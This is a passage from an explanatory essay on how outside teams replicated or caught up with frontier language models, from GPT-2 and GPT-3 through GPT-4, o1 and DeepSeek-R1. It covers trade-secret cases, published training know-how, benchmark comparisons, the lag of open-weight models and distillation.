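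Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains the law behind the ruling. Courts in many places accept the argument that a former employee in a similar new job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets, but California's courts reject it because it would amount to a ban on working for competitors. The company that sues has to show that its rival acquired, disclosed or used a secret, and mere possession is not enough.

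xAI tried again with a narrower complaint about one engineer, Xuechen Li. It alleged that he had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him and had discussed information connected with Grok 4, xAI's model of July 2025. It also claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other post-training. In June 2026 Lin dismissed this version for good. She held that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* recounts. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and has said that Li never worked there and that it never obtained any xAI secrets. Since the case ended before trial, the public still doesn't know whether any post-training know-how changed hands.

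Prosecutors had more success against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in a case about copied files. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), and in September sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

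According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's own AI chips, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Google had therefore written down a great deal about running clusters that its papers did not contain. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), citing Reuters, puts the total at about 14,000 pages, of which only 105 held trade secrets.

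Ding founded a company in China whose prospectus mentioned its experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. That sounds like Wigner's view of the atomic bomb. The defence argued that nobody had shown any commercial use of the material, and there is no public evidence that the company built such a platform, so the case doesn't show how far a team without Google's engineers could have got with the documents.

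So far these courts have punished an engineer who copied files and have declined to hold a company liable for hiring people with relevant knowledge. The largest pending dispute won't clarify this much, because although Apple and OpenAI are suing each other and OpenAI says that 400 Apple employees have joined it, the alleged secrets concern devices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). For now, a rival with enough money, unlike a fraudster, can lawfully hire people who have much of the know-how that a paper leaves out.

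### How much has become public

Developers and academics have published much of what OpenAI left out of its 2020 GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues wrote only that they had split the model within each matrix multiplication and across its layers. Nvidia had released code for splitting the multiplications in September 2019, in a library called Megatron-LM. In 2021, Nvidia engineers explained how to combine both kinds of split efficiently.

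Part of each layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a simple function f to every number and multiplies the result by another matrix, B. To use two chips, Megatron-LM cuts A into two blocks of columns and B into two blocks of rows:

f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂

Each chip computes one term on the right, and the chips exchange results only to add the terms. If the engineers cut A into rows instead, the chips would also have to exchange numbers before applying f, which would slow every layer. The GPT-3 paper does not specify which way to cut A.

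DeepSpeed, a free library from Microsoft, deals with memory. In the simplest way of sharing out the work, every chip keeps a full copy of the model. Foreman counts 16 bytes per parameter in the ordinary 32-bit format: four for the weight, four for its correction and eight for the optimiser's records. A model the size of GPT-3 would need

175 billion × 16 bytes = 2.8 terabytes

on every chip, which is far more than any chip holds. DeepSpeed can divide all of it among the chips and fetch each piece when a layer needs it. With 384 chips, that leaves 7.3 gigabytes on each, not counting the activations.

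OPT-175B and BLOOM both used code from Megatron-LM. Sid Black, a main developer of the open 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, was glad to have Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed but found them frustrating and slow to extend. The libraries reduce the engineering a newcomer has to do, but using them doesn't teach anyone what to do when a run fails.

Bekman's handbook, *ML Engineering*, goes some way towards that, with chapters on choosing starting weights, detecting overflow and working out why a program has hung. It gives the rule for the spread of the starting weights, so an engineer can calculate the value for wide layers before reserving any chips, instead of accepting the default of 0.02. A reader can now avoid the failure that stopped BigScience's trial model in its first few thousand steps. But the rule depends on the rest of the design. Ai2 later trained its OLMo 2 models successfully with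 0.02, in layers up to 5,120 wide and with extra normalisation steps.

Hugging Face has published two long guides. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* (2025) explains how to spread training over many chips, and *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. After about a trillion tokens, the SmolLM3 engineers noticed that the model was scoring lower than it should. They had split its layers among several chips but had given every chip the same random seed, so blocks of weights that should have started out different were identical. They restarted training from the beginning. A reader can avoid this particular failure by giving each chip its own seed, which takes about one line of code. The faulty run's loss curve looked normal, so a less watchful team might have finished it.

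Some projects publish almost everything. Ai2 releases the training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models, and Marin, a project that began at Stanford, posts its experiments online as they run, including failed ones. Marin's engineers eventually stopped the spikes in their 32-billion-parameter model with QK-norm, a step that rescales certain numbers inside each layer. The OLMo 2 report had recommended this step before the Marin run began, so publishing a remedy evidently doesn't ensure that even a well-informed team will use it in time.

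DeepSeek's reports describe much larger models but leave out more. The report on DeepSeek-V3 (2024), a model with 671 billion parameters, explains how the team trained with 8-bit numbers and kept its chips busy while they exchanged data. DeepSeek states that no loss spike ever forced it to return to an earlier checkpoint. The report gives little information about where the 14.8 trillion tokens of text came from.

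People can now learn cluster reliability in a classroom. OPT's engineers restarted their run by hand at least 35 times. Foreman teaches a launch command that reserves 522 machines, trains on 512 and swaps in a spare when one fails. It also watches for runs that hang without an error message. In May 2026 one of Argonne's jobs stopped producing output after step 37, and the command stopped it after 30 minutes. No error report identified the faulty machine, so the command swapped one out blindly and restarted the job. Nobody was supervising the run, which reached step 296 before its allotted time ran out.

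### What is still missing at the largest scale

Foreman's name is on a 2024 edition of Bekman's handbook, so he was familiar with the published lessons of OPT and BLOOM. Argonne's 80-billion-parameter model diverged anyway. The team tried three optimisers, which failed at steps 5, 9 and 14. The longest attempt used about 6,100 node-hours (a node-hour is one machine running for an hour). Short tests to find a safe learning rate were misleading, since the optimiser with the safest-looking range failed first.

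Foreman blames the combination of the BF16 number format and layers 9,216 wide. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because BLOOM used BF16 with layers 14,336 wide. He reports that a long warm-up and gradient clipping kept the model stable, but his list of production runs still shows the 80-billion-parameter model as failed.

Larger clusters also turn small delays into large ones. Suppose that saving a checkpoint stops training for δ seconds, that the run fails every M seconds on average, and that the engineers save every τ seconds. The share of time they lose is roughly

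δ/τ + τ/(2M)

where δ/τ is the time spent saving and τ/(2M) is the work lost in crashes. The total is smallest when τ = √(2δM). Foreman measured a pause of about 24 seconds for a 20-billion-parameter model. With a failure every three hours, roughly what Meta had with 16,000 chips, the best interval is 12 minutes and the loss is about 7 percent. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would fail every half hour. The best interval would fall to about five minutes and the loss would rise to 16 percent, before counting the time it takes to restart.

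The usual remedy is to save checkpoints in the background while training continues, which cut the pause at Argonne to 5.4 seconds. The team's first version took down a whole job because all the machines wrote their checkpoints over the network that training was using. A team working on a small cluster might never have seen the fault. Foreman now limits how many machines write at once, and anyone can copy that. Operators of much larger clusters have probably met other faults of this kind, but few have published a detailed account.

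The public training logs do not cover the newest or largest runs. The 2024 edition of ML Engineering lists logs from six projects, the newest from 2023 and the largest with 176 billion parameters. Meta and DeepSeek have since described bigger runs, but in finished reports rather than daily logs, so readers see few of the decisions that turned out to be wrong. There is even less public material on post-training at the leading laboratories, particularly on how they design the scores for reinforcement learning.

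Even published cost figures omit most of the experimenting. DeepSeek reported that the computing for V3 cost about $5.6 million, excluding all earlier research and trial runs. Rethink Priorities estimates that about three quarters of OpenAI's spending on computing for GPT-3 went to work other than the final run, and the GPT-3 paper describes very little of that work.

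## How long did outsiders take to match GPT-2 and GPT-3?

Outsiders eventually built models like GPT-2 and GPT-3 despite what the papers left out, but how long they took depends on what counts as a match. A team replicates a model if it rebuilds it, aiming for the same design and performance. It emulates the model if it reaches similar performance with its own design, and surpasses it if it reaches better performance. These can happen in any order. For example, DeepMind had trained a better model than GPT-3 well over a year before Meta announced a replica.

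Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, which supplied the cost estimates for GPT-3, defines replication strictly. The new team must train a model with an identical architecture from random starting weights, and it must score within 2 percent of the original on the same benchmarks. Few teams have a reason to try this, because a company that can train a model this large would usually rather improve on the design. The date of the first emulation is therefore a better measure of how soon rivals caught up, while an attempted replication is a better test of whether the paper contained enough information.

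### GPT-2 and its staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest of its four versions had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the company withheld this version, the dataset and the training code because people might use the model to produce fake news, spam or abuse. OpenAI released a paper and the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and Synced (2019) reported the release of the full model on 5 November.

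OpenAI acknowledged in February that some researchers could reproduce its results. It said it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

Outsiders first publicly matched GPT-2's size three months later. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes Grover, a model that writes news articles and can also detect articles written by models. The team, from the University of Washington and Ai2, used GPT-2's architecture with the same 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, but trained it on 120 gigabytes of news. Training took two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPUs (chips designed for machine learning) and cost about $25,000. Collecting the text cost another $10,000.

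Grover was an emulation, since its developers wanted a model that could write an article to fit a given headline, author and date. They measured it by perplexity, which comes from the loss:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

Perplexity is calculated from the probability a model gave to each token that followed. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On news articles, the two smaller Grover models had perplexities more than five points lower than GPT-2 models of the same size. This gap is a poor measure of skill, because Grover was trained on news and GPT-2 on all kinds of web pages.

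Other groups caught up without announcing it. In August 2019 OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although nobody had yet released a model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI did not name the groups or say how close their copies were. By then Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters.

### Three students and two copies

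*Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) describes an attempt to replicate GPT-2 from its paper. Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had never used a TPU or a transformer. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project. Google lent him a TPU cluster that he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's, and he trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on it for about a week.

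He had to guess how OpenAI had changed the learning rate during training and how it had joined separate texts together, because the paper did not describe either. He could not fit OpenAI's optimiser into the chips' memory, so he used one that needed less. He collected his own text from links on Reddit, as OpenAI had done, but used newer links and different software to extract the text.

Leahy planned to publish the model on 1 July 2019 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI then helped him test it properly, and Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) gives the results (lower perplexity is better).

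| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which had less than a tenth as many parameters. He blamed its weakness on differences in his training setup and settings. His own tests had not revealed it, partly because he had let training text mix with test text. If he had published in July without OpenAI's help, historians might now date the first public replication of GPT-2 to less than five months after its announcement.

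Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released OpenGPT-2 in late August 2019, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and more than two months before OpenAI released the full model. Their write-up, also called *OpenGPT-2*, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google donated. Neither student had worked on language models before, though two Brown professors are also named as authors.

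Gokaslan and Cohen started from Grover's code, changed it to predict ordinary text as GPT-2 did, and kept nearly all of Grover's settings. To rebuild the training data, they followed Reddit links that had received more than three upvotes, extracted the text, kept the English pages and removed near-duplicates. OpenAI had published few details of how it cleaned its data, so the students chose their own limits on document length, with a minimum of 128 tokens and no maximum. A sample that OpenAI released later contained documents as short as 40 tokens and none longer than 1,024.

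They report "similar perplexities over most datasets", which is weaker than Cottier's 2 percent and is their own measurement. They wrote to OpenAI several times to ask about the model and how to evaluate it, but got no answers. Even so, their model seems to have come much closer than Leahy's. The comparison suggests that working code with tested settings helped a newcomer more than a powerful cluster did, although the two projects differed in too many ways to prove it.

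The students' dataset became more popular than their model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that the dataset was being downloaded nearly 500,000 times a month.

OpenAI kept the full GPT-2 from the public for nine months, but a similar model was available after six. When it released the full version, OpenAI noted that others had already released larger models and said it had kept to its schedule to provide a test case for staged release.

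Later figures make GPT-2 look easier to copy than it was. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes a program that trains the smallest GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens. That takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The full-sized Grover saw about 420 billion tokens, which comes to

6 × 1.5 billion × 420 billion ≈ 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs

or roughly 500 times as much. At the 2024 price per operation, Grover would still have cost about $10,000 to train. Most of the apparent fall from $25,000 to $20 therefore comes from training a smaller model on less text.

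### The GPT-3 timeline

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. Its final training run cost an estimated $12 million, about 240 times what the Brown students' run would have cost at cloud prices. The table gives the dates of the main models that followed, based on Cottier's study and the developers' papers and announcements. Some training dates are estimates.

| Model and developer | Training finished | Announced | Months after GPT-3's announcement | Comparison with GPT-3 |
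|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA, Naver | Unknown | May 2021 | 12 | Korean model, strength uncertain |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo, AI21 Labs | About June 2021 | August 2021 | 14 | Similar size and purpose |
| Gopher, DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | 18 | Better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI | January 2022 | February 2022 | 20 | Aimed at replication, weaker |
| PaLM, Google | About November 2021 | April 2022 | 22 | Clearly better |
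| OPT-175B, Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | 23 | Declared replication, roughly equal by Meta's tests |
| BLOOM, BigScience | July 2022 | July 2022 | 25 | Own aims, many languages |
| GLM-130B, Tsinghua University | July 2022 | August 2022 | 26 | Own design, better by its developers' tests |

Gopher was probably the first model to surpass GPT-3. DeepMind finished training it seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3 and kept it private for another year. In the paper, DeepMind reported that Gopher beat the best previous models, including GPT-3, on 100 tasks, or 81 percent of those compared. Anyone relying on public announcements in the spring of 2021 would have thought that nobody had caught up with OpenAI.

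HyperCLOVA shows how little an announcement can reveal. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gave its model 204 billion parameters and mentioned 560 billion tokens of text. If Naver trained the model once on all of that text, it used

6 × 204 billion × 560 billion ≈ 6.9 × 10²³ FLOPs

which is about twice GPT-3's compute. But a public database of large models lists 5.4 × 10²², about a sixth of GPT-3's. Naver published a detailed paper only on smaller versions, with up to 82 billion parameters, so outsiders can't tell which figure is right.

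Parameter count alone can also mislead. PanGu-α, which Huawei and several Chinese institutions announced in April 2021, had 207 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. But its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion, and it was very likely weaker. A timeline based on size alone would wrongly put it a month ahead of HyperCLOVA as a public rival to GPT-3.

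EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers that Leahy helped found after his work on GPT-2, originally aimed to replicate GPT-3 but didn't succeed. Two people did most of the work on its GPT-NeoX-20B model, using chips that a cloud company lent them. The model has about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters, and training it took about 9.3 × 10²² FLOPs, or 30 percent of GPT-3's compute. The team had already trained a model with 6 billion parameters and had asked researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere for advice. Even so, Stella Biderman, one of the team's leaders, thought they had "probably got a bit lucky" given how little testing they had done.

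### Did OPT-175B really match GPT-3?

Zhang and colleagues say their primary goal was to replicate GPT-3, and they call OPT-175B "comparable" to it. Meta kept GPT-3's depth and width but not its activation function, and it used different training text because nobody outside OpenAI could obtain the original. Meta's text came to about 180 billion tokens, so some of it had to be repeated to reach GPT-3's 300 billion. OPT-175B is therefore a loose replica at best by Cottier's definition, although he counts it as a successful one.

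Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 standard tasks, using OpenAI's prompts where they could. In the zero-shot tests, which give no worked examples, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks. The paper reports that it did worse on three but names only two, ARC Challenge (science questions) and MultiRC (reading). It did better on WIC, the test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On the other three, neither family of models improved steadily with size.

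Those three tests had few questions. The smallest has 56, so a single answer moves the score by 1.8 percentage points. For a model that gets about half of them right, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 56) ≈ 0.067

or nearly 7 points. A test this short can't show whether two models are within 2 percent of each other.

Zhang and colleagues left the MultiRC and WIC tests out of their averages because one seemed to favour GPT-3 and the other OPT. They could not reproduce GPT-3's published MultiRC score even by running GPT-3 itself through OpenAI's paid service, and concluded that OpenAI had probably run the test differently. The GPT-3 paper apparently left out some know-how about testing the model as well as about training it.

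On average, OPT-175B performed about as well as GPT-3 in the zero-shot tests but worse when the prompt included worked examples. Zhang and colleagues describe the averages as similar in their text, but they acknowledge in a graph caption that OPT "lags behind". The gap matters more than its size suggests, because learning from examples in the prompt was the ability named in the title of GPT-3's paper.

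OPT-175B did much better than GPT-3 on a test of recognising hate speech, scoring 0.812 to 0.672 in one version with several examples. It also showed slightly more stereotyped preferences (69.5 against 67.2). Zhang and colleagues suspect that both results reflect the Reddit discussions in OPT's training text. They warn that OpenAI's service may have included safety controls that the original GPT-3 lacked, which would make the hate-speech comparison unfair.

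The developers made all of these measurements themselves. In late 2022, researchers at Stanford published HELM, which ran 30 language models through the same tests. OPT-175B won slightly more of its head-to-head comparisons on accuracy than the original GPT-3, while BLOOM won fewer. But on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing would score 25 percent, GPT-3 scored about 42 percent, GLM-130B 34, OPT-175B 32 and BLOOM 30.

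GLM-130B's developers had reported a score about one point above GPT-3's on the same benchmark. HELM used its own prompts and only five of the 57 subjects, so its result doesn't disprove theirs, but it shows how much a claim of parity can depend on the test. BLOOM's low score is easier to explain, since its training text covered 46 human languages and was only about 30 percent English.

OPT-175B replicated GPT-3 in the sense that it was a model of the same size and kind with roughly the same average ability, but the two are not interchangeable. BLOOM was never meant to be a copy. By the time Meta published OPT-175B, OpenAI was selling an improved version of GPT-3 that scored about 57 percent on the same MMLU questions. Meta had roughly matched what OpenAI had in 2020, so it was further behind OpenAI's best model in 2022 than the announcement suggested.

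### Where the months went

Meta's team took about 78 days to copy GPT-3, from the start of the OPT-175B project to a finished model, including the false starts and crashes in its logbook. The 23 months often cited for the copy also include the time before the project began and the nearly four months Meta took to publish afterward. Counting back from January 2022, when the model was finished, the team must have begun in October 2021, about 17 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Meta gained experience on smaller models during those 17 months, so they can't all count as time spent struggling with the paper.

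Publication delays distort the other intervals too. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did, and that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months earlier. DeepMind's lag can therefore be any of three figures:

| Measured from | Measured to | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's announcement | End of Gopher's training | 7 |
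| Earliest date for the GPT-3 paper | Earliest date for the Gopher paper | 13 |
| GPT-3's announcement | Gopher's announcement | 18 |

Seven months is the most relevant of these figures for judging how fast a rival can respond to a published result, but DeepMind was not starting from nothing. It began building larger language models soon after Geoffrey Irving joined from OpenAI in October 2019, before it had heard of GPT-3. Irving says that GPT-3 gave the work an extra push within the organisation. A laboratory with no such work under way would probably have needed longer than seven months, and one that already had a finished plan might have needed less.

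Most organisations never tried to replicate GPT-3. Cottier knew of only two that had openly tried and published the results, Meta and EleutherAI. One succeeded and the other failed, which is too little data to give a typical time. Google probably had the means to build such a model before OpenAI did, but a former Google engineer doubted that it would have been a priority. Google's delay in producing PaLM is therefore weak evidence that such a model was hard to build.

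A public date can also be much later than the first private copy. OpenAI learned of the early GPT-2 replications only because it talked to the groups involved, and a government or criminal group would have had no reason to tell OpenAI. Cottier found no sign that an intelligence agency had secretly built a model like GPT-3, but he thought it plausible. The dates in the table can show that a developer had a model by a certain month, but they don't rule out that someone else had one sooner.

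## How long have outsiders taken since GPT-4?

Nobody outside OpenAI could try to replicate GPT-4 the way Meta had replicated GPT-3, because OpenAI withheld the sizes and settings needed to do so. Rivals could only try to match its performance, so the date when one first succeeded depends on the test used to compare them.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126. Anthropic's Claude 2 came out that July and scores 120. Claude 3 Opus followed in March 2024 and scores 127, so Anthropic took about a year to catch up. Google may have caught up a few weeks earlier with Gemini 1.5 Pro, announced in February 2024, but the version that scores 126 is from that May.

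These are closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the weights private. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, took slightly longer. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V2 as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored one point lower. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 128 after 16 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses a different test, WeirdML, and also finds that Llama took more than a year to match GPT-4.

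Such small differences in score mean little. In Epoch AI's 2026 edition of the index, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126 and the June 2023 version scores 122, so a rival could seem to have caught up sooner if it were measured against the June version.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which works through a long chain of steps before it answers. OpenAI did not publish how it made the model. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with its weights and a paper on how it was made. The table gives the intervals for both generations, using ECI scores from Epoch's October 2025 edition.

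| Original | Follower | Months between announcements | Evidence of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus (closed) | 12 | ECI 127 against 126 |
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V2 (open) | 14 | ECI 125 against 126 |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B (open) | 16 | ECI 128 against 126 |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 (open) | 4 | Strong on WeirdML, but not fully level |
| o1-preview | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | 5 | ECI 139 against 135 |
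| o1, full version | DeepSeek-R1 (open) | 1.5 | Level in mathematics, by DeepSeek's tests |
| o1, full version | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update (open) | 6 | ECI 140 against 141 |

DeepSeek's lag behind the full version of o1 was therefore either six weeks or nearly six months. The shorter figure relies on tests in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, R1 scored 79.8 percent and o1 79.2. R1 was slightly behind in competitive programming, rated 2,029 to o1's 2,061. It was clearly weaker on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts (30.1 percent against 47.0), and on one code-editing test (53.3 against 61.7).

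DeepSeek could not easily use o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. It also warns that R1's training text may have included paraphrases of older test questions. The 2025 AIME is a fairer test because it was held after R1's release. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of its 15 questions, and o1 solved 12.0. R1 did roughly match o1 in mathematics, but it was not a full substitute.

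### What DeepSeek had from others and what it found itself

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek's own pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and learned to reason almost entirely by trial and error. During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program compared the final answers to mathematics problems with known solutions and ran the code written for programming problems on test cases. The model also earned a reward for using the required format, but nothing graded its reasoning.

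The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler relative of PPO. To judge whether an answer was better than expected (the A in PPO's formula), PPO usually relies on a second model about as large as the first, which takes a lot of memory. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and consider only the reward for correctness, which is 1 or 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The optimiser then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. This is probably one reason the method needs a base model that can already solve some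 hard problems.

After 10,400 steps of this, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model. It trained the model on several thousand readable examples, then with reinforcement learning, then on a much larger set of examples, and then with reinforcement learning again.

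DeepSeek took much of this from public work. OpenAI had published PPO, and other researchers had shown that language models do better when prompted to reason step by step. DeepSeek generated its answers with vLLM, a free program for running language models. It also knew from o1 that a reasoning model could work. *DeepSeek-R1* credits the company's own staff with GRPO, the automatic rewards for mathematics, and the demonstration that rewarding only the final answer makes a model produce long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek published GRPO in early 2024, before o1 appeared, so it did not begin this research in response to OpenAI.

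Its researchers also learned several things that someone working from a general description would have had to rediscover. They first tried the method on two small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but these repeated themselves as their answers grew longer and did not improve meaningfully on the AIME. The method worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more. A cautious outsider would probably have tested the idea on a small model first, and might have given up.

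Two settings mattered in a similar way. PPO did much worse than GRPO on a mathematics test when the setting λ was 0.95, the default in most free versions of PPO, but nearly as well when λ was 1.0. The other setting was the clipping limit ε, which DeepSeek set to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning. This let the probability of a token rise to 11 times its earlier value before clipping took effect, far beyond PPO's usual range. Guo and colleagues report that a lower limit made the model worse and a higher one could make training unstable.

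The *Nature* version includes a section on failed attempts. In one, the team tried to reward individual steps of reasoning, but it was hard to define a step and to tell whether it was correct. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Science News, for *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, that by submitting to peer review DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". Small-scale reproductions of the recipe soon followed.

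The *Nature* paper also puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, for 147,000 chip-hours at an assumed $2 each. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that this comes on top of about $6 million for the base model. The $294,000 covers training R1-Zero and R1 and preparing examples, but apparently not the earlier experiments on smaller models. A reader with the recipe but no comparable base model would have had to pay much more than $294,000.

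### How far behind are open-weight models?

In one of its two measurements of the average lag of open-weight models, Epoch covered January 2023 to October 2025. It plotted the best closed score and the best open-weight score over time, then averaged the number of months between the two lines across all the scores that both reached. The average lag was 3.5 months, which Epoch gives as three in its headline, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The lag varied a lot within the period. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after 14 months, but Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for a few weeks in the summer of 2024.

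The second estimate, by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, came out in May 2026 and covers January to May of that year. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag for that day is

lag = today − last date on which the open-weight model would have been level

so it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The average was four months. Epoch calls this slightly longer than before, but four months is well inside the first estimate's interval and the method had changed, so the gap may not have widened at all.

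Both methods use a loose standard for what counts as level. Edwards and Emberson repeatedly resampled the benchmark results, recalculated every score, and treated an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. If they had required a higher score outright, the average lag would be six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so by the stricter rule Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on the day it was released.

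The average gap in score was 8 points, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so four months is a low estimate of how far behind the open-weight models were.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. AISI compared each open-weight model with closed models that had performed about equally well, and counted the months between their releases. The models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from beginner to expert level. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about equal to Anthropic's Claude Opus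 4.6, released four months earlier.

The seven-month figure comes from tests in which a model has to break into simulated company networks without help. The one AISI describes in detail has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

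In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed. But GLM-5.2 matched only models from February or earlier. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking.

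GLM-5.2 looks closer to the leaders on general ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares each model with the first closed model to reach the same score on another composite index. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 after 3.4 months, but by then the best closed model had reached 60. So one model can be three, four or seven months behind, depending on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, on which open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

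### Do short lags show that secrecy fails?

After OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3, 18 months passed before anyone announced a clearly better model. OpenAI withheld the recipes for GPT-4 and o1, yet rivals caught up with GPT-4 in about a year and with o1 in about half a year. Far more companies were trying by then, and with more money, so we can't tell from these times whether withholding the recipes slowed rivals down.

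Benchmark scores may also make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't study in advance, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch suspects that developers of open-weight models tune them harder to the public tests. The private results are also biased, because testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured server can lower the score. If the same factor applied to Epoch's four-month lag, the real lag would be nearly eight months.

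Followers can also learn from a leader's model without learning how the leader made it. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. The student learns to predict each token of the teacher's answers, with the same loss as in pretraining. It therefore gets a training signal at every token, whereas reinforcement learning on final answers gives a model only one signal for an attempt that may be more than 30,000 tokens long.

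DeepSeek compared the two methods on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It trained one version with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and another on 800,000 examples generated with R1.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| Programming problems | 40.2 | 57.2 |

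The distilled model did better on every test, although DeepSeek's comparison leaves out the cost of making R1. For a small developer, a strong model's answers may be more useful than the method used to train it. A company that publishes nothing about its methods still passes on some of its model's abilities through the answers it sells.

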